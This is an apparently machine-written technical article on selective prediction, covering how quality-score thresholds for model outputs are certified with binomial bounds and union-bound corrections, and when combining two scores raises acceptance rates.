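# Using several quality scores to decide which model outputs to accept, and dividing the failure budget among them

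## How one score is calibrated to accept outputs with a bounded error rate

Selective prediction shows users only some of a model's outputs. A program computes a quality score for each output, compares it with a threshold, and either releases or withholds the output. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes the idea as about 60 years old, and the earliest work it cites is a 1957 paper on character recognition. Large language models have revived interest in selective prediction because they write wrong answers as fluently as right ones.

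A threshold alone does not guarantee a limit on how many released outputs are wrong, but statistical methods can provide that guarantee using a set of outputs with known correct answers. Many systems have several quality scores, so their designers must also decide how to combine the scores and how to divide among them the allowed probability that the guarantee fails. Both decisions build on the single-score case.

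### A model that may answer "I don't know"

For a language model that answers trivia questions and may also reply "I don't know", one available score is the probability the model assigns to its own answer. The model writes text in small pieces called tokens and gives each a probability, and the product of these is the probability of the whole answer. The score takes very little computation, but it works less well for free-form answers, because one correct answer has many phrasings and the probability spreads over all of them. Lin and Dong (2026) warn in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* that such likelihoods may be a poor guide to whether an answer's meaning is correct.

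Another score comes from asking the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's replies, and measuring how often the answers agree. The program has to recognise different ways of writing the same answer. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 32 sampled solutions in which 1/2, 0.5 and 2/4 count as a single answer. Semantic entropy refines this idea by grouping replies by meaning and measuring how widely they are spread across the groups. Low entropy means high agreement, so its negative serves as a score where higher is better.

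Neither score cleanly separates right answers from wrong ones. A model can repeat the same mistake ten times out of ten, or give a wrong answer a high probability. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) tested probability scores on yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to allow or block a prompt, across six datasets. The threshold was set equal to the error limit, which would have kept the error within the limit if the scores had been true probabilities. The test error exceeded the limit in 105 of 250 settings (42%). In one case with a 15% limit, 60.9% of the prompts that the rule let through were harmful.

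The designer needs a calibration set of labelled outputs that played no part in training. Labelling requires a definition of "wrong", which for free-form answers is partly a convention. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) counts an answer as correct if its sentence similarity to the reference is at least 0.6, while *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.7. Lin and Dong require the designer to choose the definition before calibration and not change it afterwards. Any resulting bound covers only errors under that definition.

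### Selective error, and two things called a budget

A rule's selective error is the probability that an output it accepts is wrong. Its acceptance rate is the share of all outputs that it accepts. If a system receives 1,000 questions, answers 400 and gets 12 of those wrong, its acceptance rate is 40% and its observed selective error is 12/400, or 3%. The 600 withheld answers do not count toward the error rate. Raising the threshold usually lowers both figures, so a user who wants fewer errors will usually get fewer answers.

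The user sets two numbers before calibration. The error limit ε is the highest selective error the user will tolerate. The confidence budget δ is the permitted probability that calibration certifies a rule whose selective error exceeds ε. Names for these numbers vary between papers. Messoudi and Mansar call the error limit the "risk budget", while *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) uses "split the failure budget" to mean dividing δ in half.

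Suppose ε is 5% and δ is 10%. If a certified system releases 10,000 answers, about 500 of them can be wrong even when calibration has worked as intended. If 100 companies each collect their own calibration set and run the same procedure, on average at most ten will certify a rule whose selective error is above 5%. The others will have either a rule that meets the limit or no rule. Halving ε gives users more accurate answers, while halving δ keeps the same limit but makes it less likely that an unusually lucky calibration set leads a company to certify a rule that exceeds it. δ does not restrict how far above 5% the error of such a rule can be.

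### The binomial upper bound

When the threshold is chosen before anyone looks at the labels, each calibration output falls into one of three groups: withheld, accepted and right, or accepted and wrong. If n outputs clear the threshold, each of them is wrong independently with the same unknown probability R, called the selective error. Dong and Shinnou use this three-way split to prove that k, the number of wrong outputs among the n, follows a binomial distribution with n trials and error probability R, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin.

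For any supposed error rate b, the probability of seeing k errors or fewer is

P(at most k errors) = Σ C(n, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(n − j), summed over j = 0, 1, …, k,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. This probability falls as b rises. Start with b at the observed rate k/n and push it upward. The higher b goes, the more surprising it would be to see so few errors, and at some point the probability has dropped to δ. That value of b is the upper bound U. It is the largest error rate still compatible with so few errors at level δ.

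U lies below the true rate R with probability at most δ. This can happen only if the calibration count k is so small that, when the true rate is R, a count of k or lower has probability below δ. If c is the largest such count, then U is below R exactly when the calibration set produces a count of c or lower, and by the definition of c this has probability below δ.

Statisticians know U as the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, after a paper of 1934. Software computes it as the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. When there are no errors the sum has a single term, the condition becomes (1 − b)^n = δ, and the bound is

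U = 1 − δ^(1/n).

With δ at 10%, twenty accepted outputs with no errors give an upper bound of 10.9% on the error rate, which is a weak guarantee. Two hundred with no errors give a bound of 1.1%. If five of the 200 are wrong, the observed error rate is 2.5% and the bound is 4.6%. With six wrong, the bound rises to 5.2%.

Some authors instead use Hoeffding's inequality, which adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the observed error rate. This bound is valid and has a simpler formula, but it is very loose at low error rates. For five errors in 200 it gives 10.1%, more than twice the binomial figure. Geifman and El-Yaniv chose the binomial bound because it is the tightest possible in this setting.

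### Certifying one fixed threshold

To certify one threshold, the designer first fixes the model, the score, the definition of an error and the threshold, then collects the calibration set, counts n and k, and computes U. If U is at most ε, the rule is certified at confidence 1 − δ. Otherwise the system continues to withhold every output. In the example with ε at 5% and δ at 10%, a threshold that accepts 200 calibration outputs is certified only if at most five of them are errors.

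One can run the same check without computing U, by calculating the probability of seeing so few errors if the selective error were exactly ε. At a 5% error rate, the probability of five or fewer errors in 200 is 6.2%, which is below δ, while the probability of six or fewer is 12.4%. Messoudi and Mansar use this form, which makes the decision an ordinary hypothesis test.

A rule with a true selective error of only 3% can still fail the test if there are too few accepted outputs to show that the error is low. Labeling more data and testing again is a second attempt at the same δ and needs to be counted as one. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classification, counts such attempts by listing calibration sets of 250, 500 and 1,000 images as separate candidates.

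### Why keeping the best of many thresholds breaks the guarantee

A designer rarely knows in advance which threshold will pass the test without rejecting too many good answers. Trying 20 thresholds on the same calibration set and keeping the passing one that accepts the most outputs can raise the chance of choosing a threshold whose true error rate is above the limit.

The 10% chance of a false pass applied to one test, but here there are 20. Suppose all 20 thresholds have a true selective error just above 5%, and each has a 10% chance of passing by luck. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one passes would be 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%, and the designer would then deploy a threshold that had passed by luck. Thresholds on a single score accept many of the same outputs, so their results are correlated and the real chance is lower than 88%, but still above 10%.

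Dropping the confidence margin as well weakens error control further. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined an earlier method that selects the loosest threshold whose calibration errors look low enough after only a small correction. They constructed an exact example, with independent draws from one population, in which this method exceeds the error target. It does so even though the target applies only to the average over possible calibration sets, which is a weaker requirement than meeting the limit with probability 1 − δ.

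Messoudi and Mansar measured how often threshold rules exceed the error limit in practice. One rule picked the most useful threshold whose observed error on the calibration data was within the limit. On test data, it exceeded the limit in 108 of 209 settings, or 51.7%, though its average excess was small, at 1.17 percentage points. A rule based on Learn Then Test, a general method that certifies thresholds by hypothesis tests, exceeded the limit in only 12 of 153 settings, or 7.8%, with δ at 10%, but it certified no threshold in 129 of 282 settings. The comparison does not isolate the effect of trying many thresholds, because the first rule also has no confidence margin, and a rule whose true error is right at the limit will exceed it on about half of all test sets.

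### The union bound

To correct for testing several thresholds, the designer can list K thresholds beforehand and test each at level δ/K. This is called the Bonferroni correction. By the union bound, the chance that any of several failures occurs is at most the sum of their separate chances, so the chance that even one bad threshold passes is at most K × δ/K, which is δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold that passes meets the error limit, so the designer can look at all the results and keep the passing threshold with the highest acceptance rate.

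This argument doesn't require the tests to be independent, so it works for thresholds that share one calibration set. The list of candidate thresholds must be chosen without using the calibration labels. *ShiftGuard* uses 21 evenly spaced quantiles of each score, computed on separate data, the images used to fit the scores. The tests can receive unequal shares of δ, as long as the shares add up to δ.

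The correction makes every test harder to pass. With 20 thresholds and δ at 10%, each test runs at 0.5%. A threshold that accepts 200 calibration outputs could have five errors if it were the only candidate, but with the correction it can have only two. Two errors give a bound of 4.6%, and a third raises it to 5.4%. Because the tests are strongly correlated, the union bound is pessimistic, and some of this extra strictness adds no safety. A designer with enough labels can avoid the correction by choosing the threshold on one set and testing only that threshold at the full δ on another, as Bourigault and colleagues do in one version of their method.

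### Selection with guaranteed risk, 2017 and after

Geifman and El-Yaniv combined these pieces in a method for deep neural networks called selection with guaranteed risk. It takes a trained classifier, a score, a target error and δ. It sorts the m calibration examples by score and tries the middle one as the threshold. If the binomial bound is below the target, it tries a looser threshold next, and otherwise a stricter one. Each step halves the remaining range, so the search takes ⌈log₂ m⌉ steps and each test runs at δ/⌈log₂ m⌉. For 5,000 examples, that is 13 tests instead of 5,000. Their proof applies the union bound to these steps, although the thresholds are not strictly fixed in advance, because the search depends on the labels.

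The main score in the experiments was the probability the network gives to its chosen class, which is the largest output of its final layer. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, with a target error rate of 1% and δ at 0.1%, the method accepted 78.6% of test images and had an error rate of 0.92% on those it accepted. On the much larger ImageNet, where a prediction counted as right if the true class was among the network's five best guesses, the method accepted about 59% of images with a 2% target. Test error stayed under the reported bound in every experiment.

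The reported bounds look too tight for so small a δ. In the CIFAR-10 case, the model misclassified about 31 of some 3,900 accepted calibration images. Solving the paper's equation at 0.1%/13 gives a bound of about 1.5%, and even the undivided 0.1% gives 1.3%, but the table lists 0.99%. This discrepancy does not affect the method, but following the equation would have led to fewer accepted images at the 1% target.

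Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026), in *When should we trust the annotation?*, applied the method to identifying molecules from mass spectra, where a model ranks up to 256 candidate molecules for each spectrum. They calibrated on half of a test set of 17,556 spectra, with δ at 0.1%, and measured the results on the other half. When an output counted as wrong only if the true molecule was missing from the top 20, the method kept up to 87% of spectra at a generous error limit of 50%. The model missed the top 20 on about 52% of spectra before any were rejected. When the first-ranked molecule had to be correct, the model was wrong about 87% of the time and the method could certify only a small subset. Observed error stayed below the limit at every setting they tried.

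In their comparison, scores based on uncertainty about the ranking of candidates separated good outputs from bad fairly well, while scores based on the predicted chemical features underneath the ranking did hardly better than chance. The bound holds for both kinds because its derivation never assumes that the score is informative. With a poor score, however, fewer outputs are accepted, and at a strict limit no threshold on it will pass.

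Dong and Shinnou ran a similar calibration for language models on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, using semantic entropy over ten sampled answers. Their models were small and date from 2023 and 2024. Qwen2.5-14B was wrong on 8.8% of all questions. With the binomial bound and a 5% error limit, the calibrated rule accepted 62% of questions with a test error of 4.0%. The weaker Qwen2.5-3B was wrong on 16.3% of all questions, and 34 of 100 random calibration splits produced no usable threshold at the 5% limit. The other splits accepted 24% of questions on average. With Hoeffding's bound, six of the seven models had no usable threshold at 5% in any split.

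These results illustrate the trade-off better than they test the union bound. Dong and Shinnou prove their guarantee for K thresholds listed beforehand and tested at δ/K, but their printed algorithm tries every observed score at the full δ and keeps the loosest one that passes. They defend this as fixed-sequence testing, in which a designer tests candidates in a preset order at the full δ and stops at the first failure, but the printed algorithm continues after a failure. Wang, Duan and colleagues also leave out the union-bound correction, arguing that error typically rises as the threshold loosens. That is plausible for a good score, but the union bound does not require this assumption.

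### The assumption about future outputs

The bound assumes that calibration outputs and future outputs are independent draws from the same distribution, produced by the same frozen system. If users start to ask harder questions, or the supplier updates the model, the bound no longer applies to the system's new outputs. Messoudi and Mansar list this as the first limitation of their guarantee and expect such changes to require recalibration.

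Independence can also fail in ways that are harder to notice. The 17,556 spectra in the study by Jürgens and colleagues come from 2,998 molecules, about six spectra each. A model that misidentifies a molecule from one spectrum may well misidentify it from the others. If so, the calibration set holds less information than its size suggests, and the binomial bound is too low.

Even when the assumption holds, the limit applies to a long-run rate. A rule with a true selective error of 4% will still produce more than five wrong answers in about one in five batches of 100 accepted answers. The rate is also an average over everything the rule accepts, so a system certified at 5% can be wrong on 15% of the medical questions it answers if those questions are a small enough share of the total.

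## Deciding whether a second score is worth adding

Calibration protects users even when the score is poor, but a rule built on a poor score withholds many correct outputs. Adding a second score may recover some of them. For instance, a system that already measures how often its sampled answers agree could also use the probability the model assigns to its answer. Whether this raises the acceptance rate depends on how the two scores vary together, so a designer cannot judge it from how well each score works alone.

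### The best rule for a pair of scores

The best rule ranks outputs by p(s1, s2), the probability that an output with scores s1 and s2 is right, and accepts them from the highest down to some threshold. If a rule accepted some outputs with an 80% chance of being right and withheld others with a 95% chance, swapping equal numbers of the two would keep the acceptance rate the same and lower the expected number of errors. Accepting outputs in order of p leaves no such swap, so no other rule based on these two scores has a lower selective error at the same acceptance rate.

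Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, reach the same rule through the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about choosing between two hypotheses. Here the hypotheses are that the output is right and that it is wrong. Let L be the likelihood ratio, meaning how common a pair of scores is among right outputs divided by how common it is among wrong ones. Among all rules that withhold the same share of right outputs, the rule that accepts whenever L exceeds a threshold lets through the smallest share of wrong outputs. If π is the share of all outputs that are right, Bayes' rule gives

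p = πL / (πL + 1 − π).

p increases with L, so a threshold on L and the matching threshold on p accept the same outputs. The same is true for any other increasing function of L, because only the order of the outputs matters.

A designer can always ignore the second score, so the best two-score rule is never worse than the best one-score rule. It is better only if, among outputs with the same s1, p varies with s2 enough to move some of them across the threshold. This assumes the designer knows p. In practice, p has to be estimated from data, and a poor estimate can rank outputs worse than s1 alone.

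### Two systems whose scores look equally good

Suppose two systems each produce 1,000 outputs, 260 of them wrong, and each score is either high or low. The table gives the number of wrong outputs in each group, and we treat these proportions as the true long-run ones.

| First score | Second score | System A: wrong / all | System B: wrong / all |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | 12 / 400 (3%) | 50 / 500 (10%) |
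| high | low | 48 / 200 (24%) | 10 / 100 (10%) |
| low | high | 88 / 200 (44%) | 50 / 100 (50%) |
| low | low | 112 / 200 (56%) | 150 / 300 (50%) |

Each score alone performs identically in the two systems. Outputs with a high first score are wrong 10% of the time, and outputs with a high second score are wrong 16.7% of the time, so neither score alone can meet an error limit of 5%. In system A, requiring both scores to be high accepts 40% of outputs with an error rate of 3%. In system B, no group of outputs has an error rate below 10%, so adding the second score cannot help.

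The second score in system B predicts errors, since outputs that score low on it are wrong 40% of the time. But it does so only because it tends to be high when the first score is high. Once the first score is known, the second does not change the probability of an error.

The gain also depends on the error limit. At a limit of 10%, the first score alone accepts 600 outputs in system A. The best rule with both scores accepts the 400 outputs in the top row, then the 200 in the next row, which brings it to exactly 10%. These are the same 600 outputs, so the second score adds nothing at this limit, although it raised acceptance by 40 points at the other.

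A low correlation between two scores does not show that the second is worth adding. Random numbers would also be uncorrelated with the first score, but they would not help decide which outputs to accept.

### Building scores from the likelihood ratio

Heng and Soh use the lemma to design scores for image classifiers. The usual confidence score, the probability the classifier gives to its chosen class, is already optimal if that probability is accurate. It often is not, so they also estimate the ratio from distances. They split the training images into those classified correctly and those misclassified. For a new image, their score Δ-KNN compares the distances to its nearest neighbours in each group, measured in the classifier's internal features. The score is high when the image is near the correctly classified group and far from the misclassified one. With enough data, and under mild conditions,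 the score becomes an increasing function of the true ratio. A variant, Δ-MDS, uses distances to class averages and assumes that the features follow normal distributions.

Heng and Soh then add a distance score to a confidence score, with a weight λ on one of them. Addition is the right operation if the two scores are independent among right outputs and also among wrong outputs, because the logarithm of the joint ratio is then the sum of the two separate logarithms. Their lemma assumes a similar product form, but it allows each score to be any increasing function of its ratio, which is too broad. Stretching one score changes its weight relative to the other, so the sum keeps the right order only if both are on the logarithmic scale. In the experiments, they choose λ so that the two scores have similar magnitudes.

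Sums of two scores were tested on CLIP, a model that matches images to text, using ImageNet and six altered versions of it, such as one made of sketches. The best confidence score, the gap between the classifier's two largest raw outputs, had a selective error of 5.67%, averaged over all acceptance rates. Δ-KNN had 5.89%, and the sum of the two had 5.01%.

Pairing similar scores helped much less. Adding the usual confidence score to the gap score gave 5.61%, barely better than the gap score alone. Adding Δ-MDS to Δ-KNN gave 6.16%, which is worse than Δ-KNN alone. Both distance scores come from the same features, and both confidence scores come from the same outputs, so these pairs resemble system B.

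### Inputs unlike the training data

A classifier trained on cats and dogs will label an aeroplane as one or the other, sometimes with high confidence, because it computes its probabilities as if every input were a cat or a dog. A system that may receive unfamiliar inputs therefore has two reasons to withhold an answer: the input may be of an unfamiliar kind, or the classifier may be unsure which class it belongs to. The argument about p shows how to combine these reasons.

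Count every accepted answer to an unfamiliar input as wrong. Let r be the expected error on an input if it is familiar, and let g be how common the input is among unfamiliar inputs divided by how common it is among familiar ones. Let ρ be the number of unfamiliar inputs in the stream for each familiar one. The probability that the answer is right is then

p = (1 − r) / (1 + ρg).

Accepting when p is at least 1 − t is the same as accepting when

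r + (1 − t)ρ · g ≤ t.

The best rule is linear in r and g, so on a plot of r against g, a straight line separates the inputs it accepts from those it withholds.

Suppose a tenth of the stream is unfamiliar, so ρ is 1/9, and three images arrive. The first has an r of 5% and a g of 0.1, and its answer has a 94% chance of being right. The second has an r of 2% but a g of 20, meaning such images are 20 times as common among unfamiliar inputs as among familiar ones, and its answer has a 30% chance of being right. The third has an r of 30% and a g of 0.1, and its answer has a 69% chance of being right. Ranking by confidence alone would put the second image first, although its answer is the least likely to be right, and ranking by g alone would tie the first and third.

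Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, prove a version of this result that does not require ρ, which designers seldom know. The designer instead fixes T, the share of familiar inputs that the system must accept, and a weight α between 0 and 1 for the harm of accepting unfamiliar ones. The aim is to minimise

(1 − α) × (selective error on familiar inputs) + α × (share of unfamiliar inputs accepted).

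Accepting more than T of the familiar inputs has no benefit, because withholding the surplus at random would leave the first term unchanged and lower the second. With the share fixed at T, the selective error is the average of r over all familiar inputs, counting only accepted ones, divided by T. The share of unfamiliar inputs accepted is also an average over familiar inputs, with each accepted input weighted by g, because that weighting turns one distribution into the other. Accepting an input therefore costs (1 − α)r/T + αg. The cheapest way to reach T is to accept the inputs with the lowest cost, which means thresholding

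r + αT/(1 − α) · g.

With α at 0.5 and T at 90%, the weight on g is 0.9.

In *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) obtain the same linear form when the designer limits the share of all inputs withheld. They also give an example in which confidence alone fails. The known classes are equally likely for every image, and one further class is missing from the training data. With ten known classes, the confidence is always 10%, whether the chance that the image belongs to the missing class is 1% or 99%. One score is enough in special cases, such as a stream without unfamiliar inputs, but not in general.

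Estimating g is difficult. Franc and colleagues prove that no method trained only on familiar examples can come arbitrarily close to the best rule for every possible kind of unfamiliar input, so a designer needs either an assumption about the unfamiliar inputs or some examples of them. Franc and colleagues suggest recording unlabelled inputs from the deployed system, which will be a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones, and training a second classifier to tell this mixture from the familiar data.

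They tested this on an ImageNet classifier, using a mixture in which half the images were unfamiliar. They averaged the quantity to be minimised over all values of T, with α set to 0.5. On SSB-hard, a set of unfamiliar images chosen to be difficult, confidence alone gave 17.5%, the estimated g alone 14.3%, and the linear combination 6.4%. When they replaced the estimated g with existing scores for unfamiliarity, the best linear combination they list gave 17.4%, almost the same as confidence alone, so the optimal formula helped little without a good second score.

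The design of the experiment made a favourable result more likely, because the unfamiliar images for training and testing came from the same collection. Narasimhan and colleagues trained on one collection of unfamiliar images and tested on five others. Their familiar data was CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. On four of the five test collections, the rule trained on unfamiliar images did worse than a linear rule that used an existing score and only familiar data.

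### SIRC

Softmax Information Retaining Combination, or SIRC, is a heuristic that Xia and Bouganis proposed in 2022 for cases where the designer has no unfamiliar examples. It takes a confidence c, with a maximum of 1, and a second score s2 that tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs. The combined score is

−(1 − c) · (1 + exp(−b(s2 − a))),

where a and b come from the mean and spread of s2 on familiar data. When s2 is well above a, the second factor is close to 1 and the ranking is that of confidence. As s2 falls below a, the factor grows and magnifies the classifier's doubt, 1 − c.

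SIRC's weakness is that it multiplies the doubt by a factor. When c is 1, the doubt is zero and so is the product, so an input with full confidence gets the top score however unfamiliar it is. The linear rule adds a penalty for g and can reject such an input. With the same estimates of r and g on SSB-hard, Franc and colleagues got 6.1% from the linear rule and 13.2% from SIRC, each with its standard settings. When they tuned both rules on the test data, the figures were 5.9% and 6.6%, so much of SIRC's disadvantage on SSB-hard came from how the standard recipe sets a and b. With the same tuning on another collection, SIRC came out slightly ahead.

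When the second score is poor, the SIRC heuristic can be safer than the linear rule. In their ImageNet tests, Narasimhan and colleagues used the size of the classifier's internal features as s2. The linear rule did worse than confidence alone on all eight collections of unfamiliar images. SIRC with the same s2 did slightly better than confidence alone on four and slightly worse on the other four. A second score that does harm with one classifier can still help with another. On CIFAR-100, the same feature-size score helped the linear rule a lot, and the rule cut the average cost on one collection from 0.318 to 0.223.

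SIRC can also make results worse. In Heng and Soh's CLIP tests, its average selective error was 14.8%, compared with 8.4% for the ordinary confidence score.

### A comparison on image classifiers

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) report in *From Misclassifications to Outliers* that double scoring consistently beats single scoring. Double scoring accepts an image only if it passes both a confidence threshold and a separate threshold on an unfamiliarity score. They tested more than a dozen unfamiliarity scores on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using "near" unfamiliar images, which resemble the familiar classes, and "far" ones, such as textures, which are plainly different.

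One of their measures is F1, which runs from 0 to 100. It is the harmonic mean of the share of accepted images that are classified correctly and the share of familiar images that are both accepted and classified correctly. On ImageNet with near images, confidence alone scored 70.55. Most second scores left F1 at 70.55 or 70.56, and the best raised it to 70.70. With far images, the best second score raised F1 from 79.05 to 79.60. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-100, where the best gains were 0.25 points for near images and 2.1 for far ones.

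The selective error averaged over acceptance rates improved more. On CIFAR-100 with far images, it fell from 36.8% with confidence alone to 31.3% when the best second score was added. But one of the unfamiliarity scores reached 33.6% on its own, so the gain over the best single score was 2.3 points, compared with 5.5 over confidence alone.

Adding a second score cannot make either measure worse. Li and colleagues compute F1 for every pair of thresholds on the test images and keep the highest value. Some of those pairs set one threshold so low that every image passes it, which reproduces the single-score rule. Even random numbers used as a second score could therefore not lower the result, and would probably raise it a little by chance. The averaged error cannot get worse either, because it uses the lowest error found at each acceptance level. It even improved from 20.26% to 20.24% when Li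 and colleagues paired confidence with itself, which adds no information. Only the size of an improvement is therefore evidence that a second score helps.

A smaller experiment in the same paper is fairer. Li and colleagues chose thresholds on CIFAR-100 validation images mixed with CIFAR-10 images, then applied them to CIFAR-100 test images mixed with handwritten digits. F1 was 24.4 with confidence alone, 24.9 with the unfamiliarity score alone, and 26.0 with both, a gain of 1.1 points over the better single score. The best pair of thresholds for the test data would have reached 31.9, so the mismatch between validation and test data lowered F1 by 5.9 points, about five times the gain from the second score. The experiment covers one classifier and one pair of scores, with no uncertainty interval. F1 also lets the selective error vary, so the result does not show how many more outputs a system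 could accept at a fixed error limit.

### Two comparisons on language models

When a model repeats the same mistake in every sample, semantic entropy is zero and does not flag the error. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) found many such cases when Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, answered trivia questions. They added a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations before it answers to predict whether the answer will be right. Among answers with zero entropy, the probe often assigned a higher risk to the wrong ones. A second score should help in this situation because it changes the probability of an error even after the first score is known.

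A logistic regression then combined the two signals into one number. The experiment covered four small models from 2024 and 2025 and three sets of questions, one on general knowledge and two on medicine and biology. Each set had 1,000 questions, 150 of them for testing. For Qwen on the general knowledge questions, AUROC was 0.844 for entropy, 0.888 for the probe and 0.910 for the two combined. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one.

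Phillips and colleagues conclude that combining entropy with the probe generally improves on entropy alone. The detailed results are mixed for semantic entropy, the strongest of their three entropy measures on average. Adding the probe raised AUROC in five of the twelve pairings of model and question set, and improved the selective error averaged over acceptance rates in seven. Averaged over the four models, AUROC rose from 0.826 to 0.839 on trivia, but fell from 0.760 to 0.744 on the biomedical questions and from 0.702 to 0.691 on the medical ones. The weakest measure, the average log-probability of the answer, gained far more, but most of that gain came from the probe. For Gemma 3 4B on trivia, the log-probability alone scored 0.504, the probe alone 0.752 and the two together 0.756.

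The worst case was Ministral 8B on medical questions. Entropy scored 0.772, the probe 0.569, and the combination 0.628. The best possible combination cannot do worse than either score alone, so this loss came from estimating the combination. A likely cause is that Phillips and colleagues fitted the probe and the logistic regression on the same 700 questions. A probe looks more accurate on questions it has trained on, so the regression gives it too much weight. They acknowledge this bias but call it mild. The test sets were also small, so each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.02 to 0.06, which is larger than many of the differences.

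*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) compares acceptance rates at the same selective error, which is closer to what a designer needs. Qwen3-4B answered 1,172 multiple-choice science questions, and the researchers calibrated each score for a 10% error limit on 500 random halves of the data. With the log-probability of the chosen option as the score, the system accepted 84.9% of questions with an average error of 7.0%. With a trained regressor that combined several scores, it accepted 77.2% with the same average error. About 11% of trials exceeded the limit in both cases, so the regressor accepted fewer answers without making the system safer.

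Several of the scores in that study are functions of the same option probabilities, and three of them are identical for multiple-choice questions. Combining such scores provides little new information and still requires a fitted model, which can add its own errors. Salem and colleagues give no interval for the 7.7-point difference, and the result covers one small model and one set of questions, but it is still a clear example of a learned combination that was not worth having.

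### Testing a second score on held-out data

Whether a second score is worth adding varies so much between systems that a designer should test it on the system that will use it. The designer splits the labelled outputs for this test into two parts, fits the combination of scores on the first, and keeps the second out of the fitting. For any trained score in the combination, the fitting should use only predictions on outputs that score was not trained on.

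On the second part, the designer ranks the outputs once by the best single score and once by the combined score, then finds the highest acceptance rate for each ranking that keeps the observed selective error within the limit. The difference between the two rates is the estimated gain. The comparison is fair because the combined score is a single number, so each rule requires choosing only one threshold. A designer who tries ten second scores and reports the best one will overstate the gain, for the same reason that keeping the best of many thresholds is unsafe.

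The bootstrap can give an uncertainty interval for the gain. A program draws a sample of the same size from the second part, at random and with replacement, then recomputes both acceptance rates and records the difference. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Each repetition must use the same outputs for both rules, because much of the random variation in a sample affects both rates and cancels in the difference.

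If the whole interval lies above zero, the second score probably helps at that limit. The gain still has to justify the labels used for fitting, which could have been used to calibrate the single score. Certifying the chosen rule also requires fresh labelled outputs.

The gain from a second score is hard to measure with few held-out outputs. Suppose that, at fixed thresholds, 9% of outputs pass only the combined rule and 5% pass only the single-score rule, so the combined rule accepts 4 percentage points more. With 1,000 held-out outputs, the usual normal approximation gives a 95% interval from 1.7 to 6.3 points. With 150, the number of test questions in each set that Phillips and colleagues used, the interval runs from about −2 to 10 points, which is too wide to tell whether the second score helps. The bootstrap interval will usually be wider, because it also reflects uncertainty about the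 thresholds at which each rule reaches the error limit.

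## Choosing the form of the combined rule and dividing the tolerated error

A designer who uses two scores must choose how to combine them. The system can accept an output only if both scores pass their thresholds, or accept it if either one passes. It can also apply the second score only to outputs that the first rejects, or apply a single threshold to a weighted sum of the two. The choice affects how many outputs the system can release at a given error limit ε, and whether each part of the rule may use all of ε or only a share of it.

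### The region that each form accepts

Each output is a point on a plane, with the first score on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis. A threshold on the first score is a vertical line, a threshold on the second is a horizontal line, and together they cut the plane into four rectangles.

Requiring both scores to pass accepts only the top-right rectangle. Requiring either score to pass withholds only the bottom-left one. The two-step rule first accepts everything to the right of the vertical line, then accepts any remaining outputs above the horizontal line. With the same thresholds, it accepts the same outputs as the "either" rule, but it doesn't need to compute the second score for outputs that have already passed, and the designer can set the second threshold for the outputs that remain. A weighted sum accepts everything above a sloping line, so a high value on one score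 can make up for a low value on the other.

The table describes a system that produces 1,000 outputs, 200 of them wrong. Each output has two scores, and each score is low, middle or high. Each cell gives the number of wrong outputs and the total number of outputs, and we again treat these as long-run proportions.

| Second score | First score low | First score middle | First score high |
|---|---|---|---|
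| high | 5 / 60 | 4 / 120 | 2 / 200 |
| middle | 24 / 80 | 12 / 100 | 4 / 120 |
| low | 120 / 180 | 24 / 80 | 5 / 60 |

At an error limit of 5%, a rule that uses the first score alone can accept only the 380 outputs in the high column, because adding the middle column would raise the error rate to 7.5%. Requiring at least a middle value on both scores accepts 540 outputs with 22 errors, or 4.1%. Requiring a high value on either score accepts 560 outputs with 20 errors, or 3.6%. The weighted sum counts low as 0, middle as 1 and high as 2, and accepts any total of 2 or more. It accepts 660 outputs with 32 errors, or 4.8%.

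The weighted sum accepts the most outputs here because it can include both the centre cell and the two corners where one score is high and the other low. Different error counts in those cells would change which rule is best. If each of the two corners had 24 errors instead of 5, the "both" rule would still accept 540 outputs, while the best weighted sum would accept 440. If only the centre cell changed, from 12 errors to 30, the "either" rule would accept the most outputs, 560, while the best weighted sum would accept 500.

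Requiring both scores to be high suits cases where a low value on one indicates a problem whatever the other score is. For example, a low score for how familiar an input is matters even when a classifier is confident, because its confidence means little on unfamiliar inputs. Requiring only one high score suits scores where a high value is strong evidence on its own, such as an exact match with a trusted database. A weighted sum suits scores that each add some evidence of their own.

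### Two certified rules do not make a certified combination

Once the thresholds and weights are fixed, each of the four forms is a single yes-or-no rule. The designer can run it on the calibration set, count the accepted outputs and the errors among them, and compute the binomial upper bound as for one score. This uses the whole ε and the whole δ. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) generalizes this approach to rules with any number of adjustable parameters. It also removes the assumption, made by earlier methods of this kind, that a rule's error falls as a threshold rises.

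That freedom matters because adding a condition to a rule can raise its error rate. For example, two rules might each accept 100 outputs, 5 of them wrong, so that each meets a 5% limit. Suppose they accept the same 5 wrong outputs but have only 15 correct ones in common. Accepting only the outputs that both rules accept would give 20 outputs with 5 errors, an error rate of 25%. Accepting every output that either rule accepts would give 180 outputs with the same 5 errors, a rate of 2.8%.

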